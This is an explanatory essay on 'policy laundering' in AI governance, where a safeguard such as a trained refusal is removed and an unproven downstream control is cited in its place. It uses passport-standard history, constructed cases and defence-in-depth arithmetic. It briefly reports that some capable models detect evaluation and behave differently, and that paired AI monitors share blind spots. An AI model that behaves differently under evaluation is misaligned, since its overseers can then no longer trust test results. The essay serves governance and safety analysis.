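# Policy laundering in AI governance: safeguards removed early, enforcement promised later

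## The layers of AI governance and the original meaning of "policy laundering"

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical measures and contracts that governments and companies use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence systems. These controls apply at different stages, from the writing of a law to the point where someone's use of a model causes harm. A legislature or a company can therefore loosen one control and tell its critics that a later one will deal with the same risk. Sometimes the later control works, and sometimes it never arrives or is much weaker than the one it replaced. The name for the second case, "policy laundering", is borrowed from civil-liberties disputes of the early 2000s, when critics applied it to governments that passed unpopular measures through international bodies and then adopted them at home as obligations.

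The idea of layered governance predates the current generation of AI models. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a scheme by Gasser and Almeida that places layers of governance on top of the technology, including a technical layer and a public policy layer of laws, standards and codes of conduct. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for US lawmakers, instead divides the field by actor, from chip manufacturers and cloud providers through model developers and application deployers to end users. The governance stack is the full set of layers at which somebody can control an AI risk, from statute and company policy through training and contract to monitoring, enforcement and liability. "Upstream" means earlier in the sequence from rule-making and model development to use and its consequences, and "downstream" means later. A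 developer trains a model, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it inside an organisation. One company often does both.

### One risk through every layer

A person who wants to make a dangerous pathogen might ask an AI model for help. Curl and Rozenshtein list this among the security threats from AI, which may make it easier for non-state groups to develop biological and other mass-casualty weapons.

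The first layer is statute, which legislatures control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks before any harm occurs and to report critical safety incidents afterward, with civil penalties for noncompliance. As Curl and Rozenshtein describe them, the two laws require a developer to have a public plan for the pathogen risk but leave much of the plan's content to the developer, so the statutes already depend on a layer below them. Still, no other layer has the same reach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law.

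A technical standard fills in what a statute leaves vague, such as how a laboratory should test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, or what counts as a serious attempt to get round the model's defences. Standards bodies and public institutes write these documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. A standard works before harm occurs, but it usually binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it.

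The next layer is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how these policies usually work. The developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose severe risk without stronger protection. It then tests its models and adds safeguards if one has crossed the threshold. In the pathogen case, the threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to someone with only basic training in biology. All of this should happen before release. The developer controls every step, including the policy's wording, and METR found provisions on updating the policy at twelve companies.

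Training is the layer closest to the model. The developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, and the refusal takes effect when the request arrives, before the person has learned anything. This safeguard's strength is that it works even if the developer doesn't know who is asking. For the same reason, a model may refuse a vaccine researcher as well as a would-be attacker, which is a common complaint.

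Contracts and usage policies govern people. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's models, and a contract can bind a particular deployer to those rules or to different ones. A rule against weapons work does not stop anyone from typing a question, and its force depends on what the developer does after a breach, such as suspending the account or seeking a remedy under the contract. This layer is easy to place too early in the sequence because the rules are written before any harm occurs.

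The safety stack is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer uses around a deployed model to catch dangerous requests and answers. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that scores text for signs of a given danger. It can block an answer about the pathogen before the user sees it. Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations and may find the attacker only after the model has answered some of the questions. The developer can run both when the model is on its own servers, but it may not see any requests or answers if a deployer runs the model on separate hardware.

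Enforcement and liability come last. A developer can close an account, a regulator can investigate and fine a company, and police can arrest the person. These steps follow a breach but, with luck, still come before a pathogen is released. Courts decide liability when injured people sue for compensation. Curl and Rozenshtein classify tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as both kinds of control, because it compensates victims after the harm and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

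Whether a control acts before or after harm matters more for some risks than for others. Nobody can undo an epidemic, and Curl and Rozenshtein find prevention more valuable where harm is irreversible or moves fast. They also note that developers bear the initial cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers, whereas after-the-fact remedies leave victims to bear the loss first and then seek compensation through a slow and uncertain legal process. But there are also honest reasons for placing a control late. Prevention requires somebody to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and a rule far upstream is blunt. Some harms also depend on context that a developer cannot see. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point about model evaluations, which cannot by themselves prevent the harms of AI in use, even when done well.

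Harms also don't always occur in the order of the layers. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments by AI companies over the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so there were no customers to monitor or hold to usage policies. A promise to control a risk "at deployment" does little to prevent harm that occurs before release.

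"Guardrail" can mean any rule or technical measure meant to prevent a given harm, including a statute. People who sell or build AI products often use the word more narrowly. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026), for example, applies it to tools that clean up prompts and constrain responses. In quotations about models, "guardrails" usually refers to trained refusals and filters. An official who objects to guardrails may therefore have no objection to a law, and a company that says its guardrails remain in place may mean only the filters.

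### Policy laundering through international bodies

Hosein (2004) argued in *The sources of laws* that policies on privacy and civil liberties increasingly came from international dealings, although most people assumed they came from national debate. He named policy laundering as one of the mechanisms, alongside modelling and forum shifting. In modelling, a government copies a framework from another country, often selectively. In forum shifting, it chooses whichever international body best suits its purposes. In Hosein's account, the result in each case is that governments develop a policy outside the national forums that would normally debate it, then adopt it at home in their own interest. Open Rights Group's *Policy Laundering*, a campaigners' guide, describes policy laundering in three steps: a government finds an international institution, lobbies the other governments there, and afterwards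 blames the institution in its own parliament.

The standard example is the biometric passport. According to World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2005), a law the US Congress passed in 2002 required countries whose citizens could visit without a visa to have a biometric passport programme by October 2004. The passports had to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a specialised United Nations agency. The US legal requirement therefore depended on decisions made at ICAO, where the United States had a seat.

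We know what happened there mainly from State Department papers that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained and quoted in its white paper *Naked Data* (2004). The plan was to put a radio-readable chip in each passport, holding the traveller's printed details and a digital photograph. A technical report in May 2003 recommended encrypting the data, but by August the State Department had decided that it should be readable "free and clear". Its officials saw little risk in "skimming" (secretly reading the chip from a distance), since the same information was already visible on the page. In October they also rejected a scheme in which a reader would need a code printed inside the passport to unlock the chip. Germany led the objections, and Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also raised concerns. One US official reported that this kind of protection would be optional because the US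 objected to it. Meanwhile, the ACLU tried to send a representative to ICAO's meeting in Cairo in March 2004 and asked to attend another in Montreal that May, but got into neither.

Critics compared the practice to money laundering because of how the policy returned home. Barry Steinhardt, who ran the ACLU's technology programme, predicted in an ACLU statement that the US government would defend steps towards a national identity system, which voters would never accept directly, as "necessary to comply with international standards". Yet the 2002 law did not bind the United States. *RFID passport*, a legal argument from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes the State Department acknowledging this. Europe showed a similar pattern, in which the domestic policy could go further than the standard used to justify it. Galexia recorded that ICAO had chosen face recognition as the common biometric,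 but according to Privacy International's *Open letter to UN Agency on dangers of biometric passport standard*, the European Union was already citing the call for biometric passports to support a central store of fingerprints.

The ACLU's evidence is good on the mechanics because it quotes officials' own memos, which show the United States pressing for the weaker standard against other governments. The evidence on motive is thinner, since no official in the quoted passages describes ICAO as a way around Congress, and the ACLU was a party to the dispute and had itself been excluded from the discussions. I would not want the concept to depend on proof of a plan to bypass Congress, and later scholarship did not require such proof.

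Hayes (2012), in *Counter-Terrorism, "Policy Laundering," and the FATF*, applied the idea to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Hayes expressly declined to accuse the task force of deliberately circumventing democracy. For him, the crucial features are that a policy skips public deliberation, sidesteps parliaments and marginalises civil society. In one of his examples, the World Bank dropped a draft handbook on laws for non-governmental organisations in the late 1990s after those organisations lobbied against it. A few years later the Bank adopted the task force's recommendations and helped to enforce them, and it was soon pressing countries to set minimum standards for regulating the same sector.

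By then, an organised campaign was using the phrase. In April 2005 the ACLU, Privacy International and Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, launched the Policy Laundering Project at a conference in Seattle to watch international bodies and build contacts who could influence them. Besides passports, the ACLU pointed to rules that would make internet providers keep records of their customers' communications. The idea had failed in the United States, but the Bush administration was pressing the European Union to adopt it, which the ACLU saw as an attempt to soften resistance at home. Statewatch objected to the same plans in Europe, and to compulsory fingerprinting for passports.

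### From international forums to layers of control

The newer sense of policy laundering keeps the original pattern, in which a decision that would meet resistance if somebody proposed it openly passes through another body and comes back looking legitimate. But the decision now passes between layers of control, and it may never leave the country or even the company. For example, a developer might remove a trained refusal for one customer and cite its usage policy as the remaining protection. Policy laundering in this sense means weakening a safeguard at one layer and justifying the change with a promised control that nobody has shown to be equivalent.

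ICAO gave a passport policy the authority of an international agreement, and that agreement existed by the time governments cited it. A promised control offers assurance that the risk is still in hand, but the control may not exist yet. With both kinds of laundering, one has to ask who really wrote the policy and whether the public had a say. With the newer kind, one also has to ask whether the promised control works against the same danger as the safeguard it replaces. In the passport case, the one protection that the United States backed was a digital signature, which reveals whether someone has altered the data on the chip. It does not stop a stranger from reading the data, so it cannot replace a safeguard against skimming.

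The newer sense of "policy laundering" is not established, and no author appears to use it. Hosein returned to the older concept in *Revisiting policy laundering and modern international policy dynamics* (2013), and Papers, Please!'s *DHS using ICAO again for policy laundering* applied the phrase to US efforts to spread passenger screening through the same aviation body. The older mechanism also has AI examples. American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023) accused industry of seeking trade rules that would limit or ban government oversight of AI, and The Next Web's *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* reported a similar charge from a US senator.

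The concept closest to the newer sense of policy laundering is "liability laundering". Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a polemical post on a European Commission platform, uses this term to describe companies that deploy unstable AI systems, buy automated tools to oversee them, and then treat having those tools as a reason to deploy faster and more widely. Its particular criticism is that the tools run on the same kind of model as the systems they oversee, so they can fail for the same reasons.

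## When moving a safeguard counts as policy laundering

When a company removes one safeguard and points to another, its protection may improve or get worse, and the announcement will probably read much the same either way. A useful definition of policy laundering therefore needs conditions that an outsider can check. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, provides such a definition for a related practice, agency laundering. It gives the hypothetical case of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows all want the subject gone. When the complaints arrive, she answers that the committee decided.

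Rubel and colleagues break this down into five conditions. The chair is morally responsible for the curriculum, she makes the committee part of the cause of the change, and she implies that the committee is neutral. This obscures her own part in the decision, so she fails to account for it properly. The last condition separates sham delegation from honest delegation. In a variant, the chair expects the same result but appoints the committee because she believes in running the department democratically. She then has to account only for setting up the committee.

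Policy laundering has a similar structure, but here the public loses protection against a risk as well as an explanation. It occurs when all of the following are true:

1. Somebody weakens a safeguard against a stated risk at one layer of governance.
2. They say that a later control will cover that risk.
3. They use this assurance to justify the weakening.
4. Nobody has shown that the later control is equivalent to the old safeguard in scope, force and verifiability.

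A "stated" risk is one that the people who wrote the safeguard named, so the replacement has to cover that risk. Weakening can mean deleting a rule, raising the threshold at which it applies or exempting a customer. Moving a commitment to another document or layer is relocation, which counts as weakening only if the commitment loses force. "Later" means that the promised control operates downstream, and often it doesn't exist yet. The assurance also has to be part of the case for the change. If a developer drops a refusal because it annoys scientists and mentions its monitoring elsewhere, the monitoring isn't the justification.

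### What equivalence requires

A new safeguard can be equivalent to the old one even if it works differently. For example, a filter may replace a trained refusal if it stops the same dangerous answers. The new safeguard should be judged against what the old one did in practice, so a replacement for a rule that nobody followed can meet this standard easily.

A control's scope is the set of people, places and uses it covers. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a short worked example of a policy that fails, in which domestic cloud providers must report large AI training runs. A developer avoids the requirement by renting computers abroad. Stricter enforcement would not help, because the domestic authority never sees the training run.

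A control's force is what it can make somebody do. In another example from *GPS-Bench*, frontier developers must report serious incidents to a public authority. A developer reports an incident but keeps the harmful system running, and the authority cannot order a pause. If a government had traded its power to block releases for this reporting duty, it would have less power to stop the harm, even though it would know more about it.

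Verifiability is whether outsiders can find out if the control works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three requirements for accountability from the scholar Bovens: somebody must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost finds the first requirement unmet for COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. Disclosure would mostly fix that, but it would help less with the most capable AI models, some of which can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training logs does not solve this problem. A developer that offers "testing" as its replacement control may therefore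 be sincere and open but still struggle to show that the results are meaningful.

Whoever weakens a safeguard has the burden of showing that its replacement is equivalent, because they chose to make the change and usually have the best access to the evidence. A fair concern is that this favours existing rules, many of which nobody ever proved to work. Comparing the replacement with the old rule's actual performance only partly addresses this concern, because somebody still has to find out what that performance was. But a reformer who thinks the old safeguard is useless can argue for removing it on that ground, without promising a replacement.

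### Whether intent matters

The definition does not include intent. Hayes took the same approach to the older kind of policy laundering, and Rubel and colleagues come close to it in one of their case studies. In 2017, journalists found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered a category for people who described themselves as hating Jews. Rubel and colleagues hold that whether Facebook knew about such problems or was merely negligent makes no difference to whether it laundered its agency. Either way, the company owed an explanation of why it had built and run the system that way, and pointing to the algorithm was not adequate.

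Policy laundering can also happen without anyone intending it. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) is a mathematical model in which a community either adopts an audited policy or keeps a baseline. The audit guarantees that the policy reduces harm as the audit measures it, but the policy can still leave people worse off if the audit's weights differ enough from what the community values. In most such cases people don't adopt the policy, and the failure is easy to see. But the policy spreads anyway when it is much more useful to each individual than the baseline, by at least 0.79 to 0.85 on the model's scale across the four families of cases. *The Two Genie Game* calls this the laundering regime and shows that it follows from the incentives and the faulty measure. This formal result doesn't show how often such laundering happens in practice.

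There are practical reasons to leave intent out of the definition. Evidence of motive is rare, and even the State Department memos in the passport dispute did not settle the question. Motives can also differ within a company, where safety staff may believe in the new control while sales staff just want the old one gone. Most importantly, a definition based on intent would reward developers for not checking whether their controls work, because a developer that never tested its monitoring could honestly say it had believed the monitoring would work.

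The drawback is that the definition covers optimists as well as liars. The two versions of the department chair differ mainly in her reasons, and most people would blame only one of them. Intent should still matter when we decide how much to blame somebody or whether to trust their next promise. But we don't need to know it to establish that a safeguard has gone and that nobody has shown the replacement to be as good.

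### Five constructed cases

Suppose a developer's model refuses questions about how viruses spread between people, and vaccine researchers complain. The developer turns the refusal off for laboratories whose identity it has checked, and has a classifier examine each answer before the researcher sees it. Before switching, it pays outside testers to attack both arrangements and publishes the results. The new arrangement stops more of the dangerous answers, and outsiders can repeat the test. This is an honest transfer to a stronger control. The developer justified weakening one safeguard by pointing to a later one, but it also showed that the later one was at least as good. If the definition of policy laundering covered this case, it would condemn almost any improvement that involved removing a safeguard.

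Suppose a legislature repeals a duty to test models before release, and the sponsors say that the tests are expensive and the risk is too small to justify them. This isn't policy laundering, because the sponsors don't promise a later control. Voters can see what they have lost and argue about whether the sponsors are right. The repeal may well be more dangerous than many cases of policy laundering, since the term refers to a fault in how someone justifies a change, regardless of how much harm the change will do.

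Good-faith changes are harder to classify when the replacement safeguard later fails. For example, a government might end its licensing scheme for high-risk models and rely instead on inspectors who audit them after release. Before ending the scheme, ministers fund the inspectors, give them the power to withdraw a model, and publish a trial in which the inspectors find and stop the same faults as the licensing office, early enough to prevent the same harm. Three years later, a new government halves the staff and the inspections stop working. The original decision was not laundering, because it should be judged by what ministers could show at the time. The staff cut is a separate weakening of the safeguard, which may or may not be justified.

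But suppose the same ministers end licensing first and sincerely promise to set up the inspectorate within a year, and then the money runs out. This is policy laundering from the day they end licensing, because they leave the public without a proven safeguard and justify it with a control that does not exist. It would have been policy laundering even if the money had arrived and the ministers had kept their word, at least until somebody showed that the inspectors could do the job.

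A control can also exist but cover only part of the risk. Suppose a developer offers a model on its own servers and also lets people download the weights. It removes the model's trained refusals and says that monitoring will catch misuse, but the monitoring covers only the servers. As *GPS-Bench* notes in a similar example, controls after release act on the provider's own service and cannot reach copies that people have downloaded. If the developer said that monitoring covers the risk, the change is policy laundering as far as the downloads are concerned. If it said that monitoring protects only the servers and that it accepts the risk from downloads, it has removed the safeguard for downloads openly. An attacker who knows about the monitoring will download the model, so a control that covers half of the users may cover far less than half of the danger.

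In the last case, a developer removes a refusal for one deployer because that deployer monitors its users. The deployer later stops monitoring to save money, and explains that the developer's model refuses dangerous requests. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but each relies on the other, and together they leave no safeguard. The developer's change was policy laundering unless somebody had shown that the monitoring was equivalent to the refusal. The deployer's change falls outside the definition because the deployer cites an upstream control. This reading is narrow, but the deployer's false claim is about a model that already exists, so anyone with access can test it in minutes, whereas a promise about later enforcement can go untested for years.

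Futurium's post on liability laundering describes circular assurance between companies and regulators. An automated tool gives the company a clean compliance report, and the regulator accepts it partly because its own AI tools seem to confirm it. Nobody has checked whether the underlying claims are true. The post presents this as a general pattern and documents no particular case, but it gives a sound reason not to treat another layer's statement that a safeguard works as evidence when testing equivalence.

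### Neighbouring concepts

Several established terms describe ways organisations look safer or less responsible than they are. These terms overlap with policy laundering, and one event can fit more than one of them.

Ethics washing is the closest term in everyday use. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook article, uses it for businesses, armed forces and public bodies that "just talk" about ethics to protect their image while carrying on as before. A company that publishes AI principles and changes none of its products is ethics washing. It isn't policy laundering, because the company had no safeguard to weaken.

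*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting an improvement in a model's general capability as an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that people use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7% across chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher MT-Bench score as progress on alignment. This would be safetywashing, but every safeguard would still be in place. It would become policy laundering if the laboratory then dropped its output filters and offered the score as proof that later tests would catch any problem.

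Decoupling, an older idea from the sociology of organisations, is a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and what it does. According to the theory, which dates from the 1970s, organisations such as schools and hospitals depend on outside confidence, so they adopt the procedures and job titles that funders and regulators expect, whether or not these improve results. They avoid close inspection because it would reveal the gap, and outsiders often prefer not to look either. Everyone involved may be acting in good faith. A hospital is decoupled, for example, if it records every approved treatment but avoids collecting data on how many patients recover, even if it has not removed a safeguard or promised another.

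A decoupled structure makes a convenient promised control because it looks complete on paper. But the same theory treats promising future reform as a different and less stable way of coping, because it amounts to admitting that the present arrangements are inadequate. Policy laundering avoids that admission by presenting the promised control as something that already makes the present arrangement acceptable.

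*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the relevant tank, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Newspapers still blamed human error. This misplaced blame did not depend on anyone having given up a safeguard in return for a promise.

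A later case from Elish is more borderline. In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Uber's software disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features while it was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to reporting that Elish cites, the Volvo's own system would probably have braked in time. Police and the press soon focused on the driver, who fits the description of a moral crumple zone whatever Uber's reasons were for disabling the features. The case is also an example of policy laundering if Uber justified disabling them by pointing to the driver, because a person who has to watch an automated system for hours is a poor substitute for an automatic brake.

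Responsibility shifting is a broader category still. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) criticizes AI companies for leaving users to manage the risks. OpenAI puts a line under ChatGPT telling people to check important information, and the companion app Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". These notices shift work and blame to the user, but they did not replace any earlier protection.

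Maitra and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for announcing looser restrictions on ChatGPT, including allowing erotica for verified adults. He had described the earlier restrictions as a way of being careful about mental health. OpenAI did weaken a safeguard against a stated risk here, so the definition could apply, depending on which control the company offered in return. Even a perfectly accurate age check cannot detect whether an adult is in a mental-health crisis, so it could not replace the old restrictions for that purpose.

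### The word "laundering"

People reasonably take the word "laundering" as an accusation because money laundering is a crime. Campaigners have also used "policy laundering" as an attack, as the ACLU did when it named its Policy Laundering Project. The term is awkward for conduct that may be innocent, especially when the definition leaves out intent.

Rubel and colleagues answer a related complaint, that "agency laundering" is just a metaphor. They reply that money laundering doesn't involve literal washing either. Criminals mix the money with legitimate income so that its source is hard to see, and any other way of obscuring where something came from can count as laundering in the same sense. This is a good defence of the word's meaning, but the word still sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, even when applied to a minister who sincerely expected an inspectorate to work.

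A neutral phrase such as "unproven substitution of safeguards" would avoid this. Companies and regulators could apply it to their own decisions, which they won't do with "laundering", and an auditor could use it in a report without starting a dispute over motives. It would probably also lead to more honest answers, since admitting that a substitution is unproven is much easier than admitting to laundering.

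But the neutral phrase leaves out the effect of the assurance. An unproven substitution may be an experiment that everyone understands to be one. In policy laundering, the promise of a later control makes a loss of protection look like a mere change of method, and people who would have opposed the loss may let it pass. The word "laundering" is worth keeping because it captures this and keeps the connection with the international cases, provided that it describes a change and its justification and doesn't judge anyone's character. "Relocation" and "promised control" are neutral and will do until there is evidence for all four parts of the definition.

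## The argument for relying on later controls, and the five conditions it needs

The argument for relying on later controls starts from the premise that a model has little information about what its output is for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing as an example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email has no access to either. A developer could therefore prevent the model from helping with phishing only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

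The same argument applies to disinformation. Even if a model refused to write anything false, propagandists could have it summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions from an attacker seeking biological weapons would be general ones about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. In 2024 they also thought that models added little to what was already on the internet, but that claim needs rechecking with each generation of models.

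Safety engineers in other fields assess a system for the setting where it will be used. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they assess a self-driving vehicle for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most capable AI models usually looks at dangers that don't depend on one application, such as bomb-making instructions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar argument about regulation. It told the US government that oversight should focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms rather than those that develop them, because deployers' choices do most to determine how an algorithm affects people. The US agency that collected this comment, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found good reasons to hold both groups accountable (*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle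 and Value Chain*, 2024).

Early restrictions also block legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model without context to miss some misuse and also refuse innocent requests. How much this matters depends on what the model refuses. They accept a blanket refusal to generate nude images, which prevents fake intimate pictures of people who never consented, but they think a refusal to write emails would be absurd.

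Later controls can respond to facts that nobody knew when the model was released. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a model can become more capable without further training. A user can let it work longer on each problem, connect it to other software, or combine it with data that the developer never had. Google's Big Sleep, for example, linked a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. A developer that tested only the model by itself might miss this ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest retesting deployed models whenever somebody discovers a new technique. A developer can also change a filter or suspend an account without retraining the model or waiting for a legislature.

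Monitoring has another advantage over refusals, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may have the finished attack as evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, but they admit that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well it worked.

The last part of the argument is that several layers of safeguards are safer than one. Engineers call this defence in depth, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A common picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases.

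All of this supports adding later controls, but not removing earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences to be mainly outside the model, but they say that aligning models is still useful. Goemans and colleagues say explicitly that they want to complement controls on models, not replace them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, likewise warns designers against treating layers as substitutes. Defence in depth is an especially poor reason for removing a safeguard, because it relies on having several.

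### The five conditions

To justify weakening an upstream safeguard, somebody has to add that a later control will do the same job. This is true only if all of the following hold:

1. The promise stays in force for as long as the risk lasts (continuity).
2. Somebody downstream may refuse or stop the harmful use (authority).
3. They can detect the harmful use and prevent it (capacity).
4. They gain more from stopping it than from letting it go ahead (incentive).
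5. The control is working before the harm occurs, or somebody can undo the harm (timing).

Suppose a developer's model refuses to write code that exploits software flaws. Security testers need such code, so the developer drops the refusal and promises that its abuse team will find criminals and close their accounts.

Continuity is uncertain from the start because the team exists under a policy that the company can rewrite. It might do so if a rival without such a team is winning its customers. If the company disbands the team, the refusal won't return automatically, so the developer or a regulator would have to notice the gap and restore the refusal.

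The team also needs the authority to act. If the developer's contracts promise large customers thirty days' notice before suspension, the team may have to wait before suspending an attacker it has identified. Regulators can have similar gaps in their powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act requires authorities to take measures such as a recall after a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but leaves comparable action on the general-purpose models underneath such systems to the European Commission's discretion. The paper also describes a "many-hands problem" with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Several companies influence what an agent does, but none of them has a complete view of the result or full responsibility for it.

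*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) proposes that the organisation using the AI make the final decision on each important action. That organisation bears the consequences and knows its own contracts and local rules, which the developer often doesn't know. The paper promotes Wang's own control scheme, but Wang is right to ask who can actually block an action under any promised control.

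Capacity covers both information and staff. The abuse team may see the code but not the computer the customer plans to use it on, so it can't easily tell whether the customer is a tester or a thief. Staffing is a problem even for large public bodies. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, across six units with different jobs. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the AI Act alone. Base pay for the Office's senior technical staff was $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR, the non-profit evaluator.

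A company loses a customer whenever its abuse team closes an account, while the victims of an attack are usually strangers. The threat of liability might give the company a reason to act anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar conflict in testing. A developer is better off not finding out how strong a hacking system it can build from its own model, because it might discover a danger it can't fix and then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

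How soon a control must act depends on the harm. An attack might take ten minutes, and the team might not review the account until the next morning. That could be good enough if the attacker stole money, because a bank may be able to refund it, but nobody can make medical records private again after the attacker has published them.

If one condition fails, the other four cannot make up for it. A skilled and motivated team that isn't allowed to close accounts can report attacks accurately but can't stop them. If the team has all the powers it needs but its software won't work until next year, attackers have a year to act before the control is in place. When any condition fails, the later control no longer gives a reason to expect safety, although harm may not follow, since attackers may be few or incompetent.

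All five conditions must therefore hold to stop an attack, unlike layers of defence, any one of which is enough. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, all five hold only about 59% of the time. In practice they are probably linked, because a company that gains nothing from enforcement is also likely to underfund it. This could raise the combined chance above 59%, but never above that of the condition least likely to hold.

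Earlier controls also fail. Users trick models into answering, and legislatures repeal laws, so later controls are compared with the old safeguard's real performance. But a trained refusal has an advantage, because the developer makes the difficult decision once, before it knows who the customer is, and nobody has to decide later that a particular customer is worth losing.

The conditions also apply to each risk separately. The abuse team might meet all five for stolen payments but fail the timing condition for medical records. The developer could then defend dropping the refusal for stolen payments, but it would need another answer for medical records.

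### How much protection a second layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of defence without working out how much protection each one adds. The calculation is simple if the layers fail independently, because the share of attacks that gets through is the product of the layers' miss rates.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts. Upstream refusals block 90% of them, leaving 100, and downstream monitoring blocks 80% of those, leaving 20. So 2% of the attempts succeed, which is 10% multiplied by 20%.

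Without the refusal, all 1,000 attempts reach the monitoring, ten times as many as before. If it still blocks 80%, 200 succeed. To get back to 20, it has to block 98%, which means cutting its miss rate from 20% to 2% and stopping 980 attempts instead of 80.

Monitoring may stop fewer than 80% of attempts under the extra load. If human reviewers can examine only 100 attempts, they will stop 80 and the other 920 will succeed. More people may also try once they hear that the refusal has been removed.

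The 900 attempts that the refusal used to stop may be the clumsy ones. If monitoring caught 99% of those and still caught 80% of the difficult 100, successes would rise only from 20 to 29. A developer with evidence of this would have a good case for dropping the refusal, but monitoring's past record can't provide that evidence because it covers only the attempts that got past the refusal.

The calculation changes if the layers overlap. Suppose monitoring alone would block 800 of the 1,000 attempts, all of which the refusal would also block. Monitoring then adds nothing while the refusal is in place, and removing the refusal raises the number of successful attempts from 100 to 200.

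| Safeguards in place | Stopped by the refusal | Stopped by monitoring | Successful attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both, failing independently | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Both, with complete overlap | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring alone | 0 | 800 | 200 |

After the refusal is removed, 200 attempts succeed whether or not the layers overlap. That is twice as many as before if they overlap, and ten times as many if they are independent. The increase is smaller with overlapping layers because people had less protection to begin with. Somebody who tested the two layers separately and multiplied the results would have expected 20 successes before the removal, but with overlapping layers there were 100. The monitoring logs would also have been empty in that case, which the developer could easily have mistaken for a sign that nobody was attacking. To find out what will happen after the removal, a developer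 has to test monitoring alone against the full range of attempts.

Complete overlap is extreme, but partial overlap seems common. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety methods and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested pairs of AI reviewers on dangerous actions by AI agents. In one pair, each reviewer missed 10.5% of the actions and both missed 5.2%, whereas both would have missed only 1.1% if their errors had been independent. Buying the second layer from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

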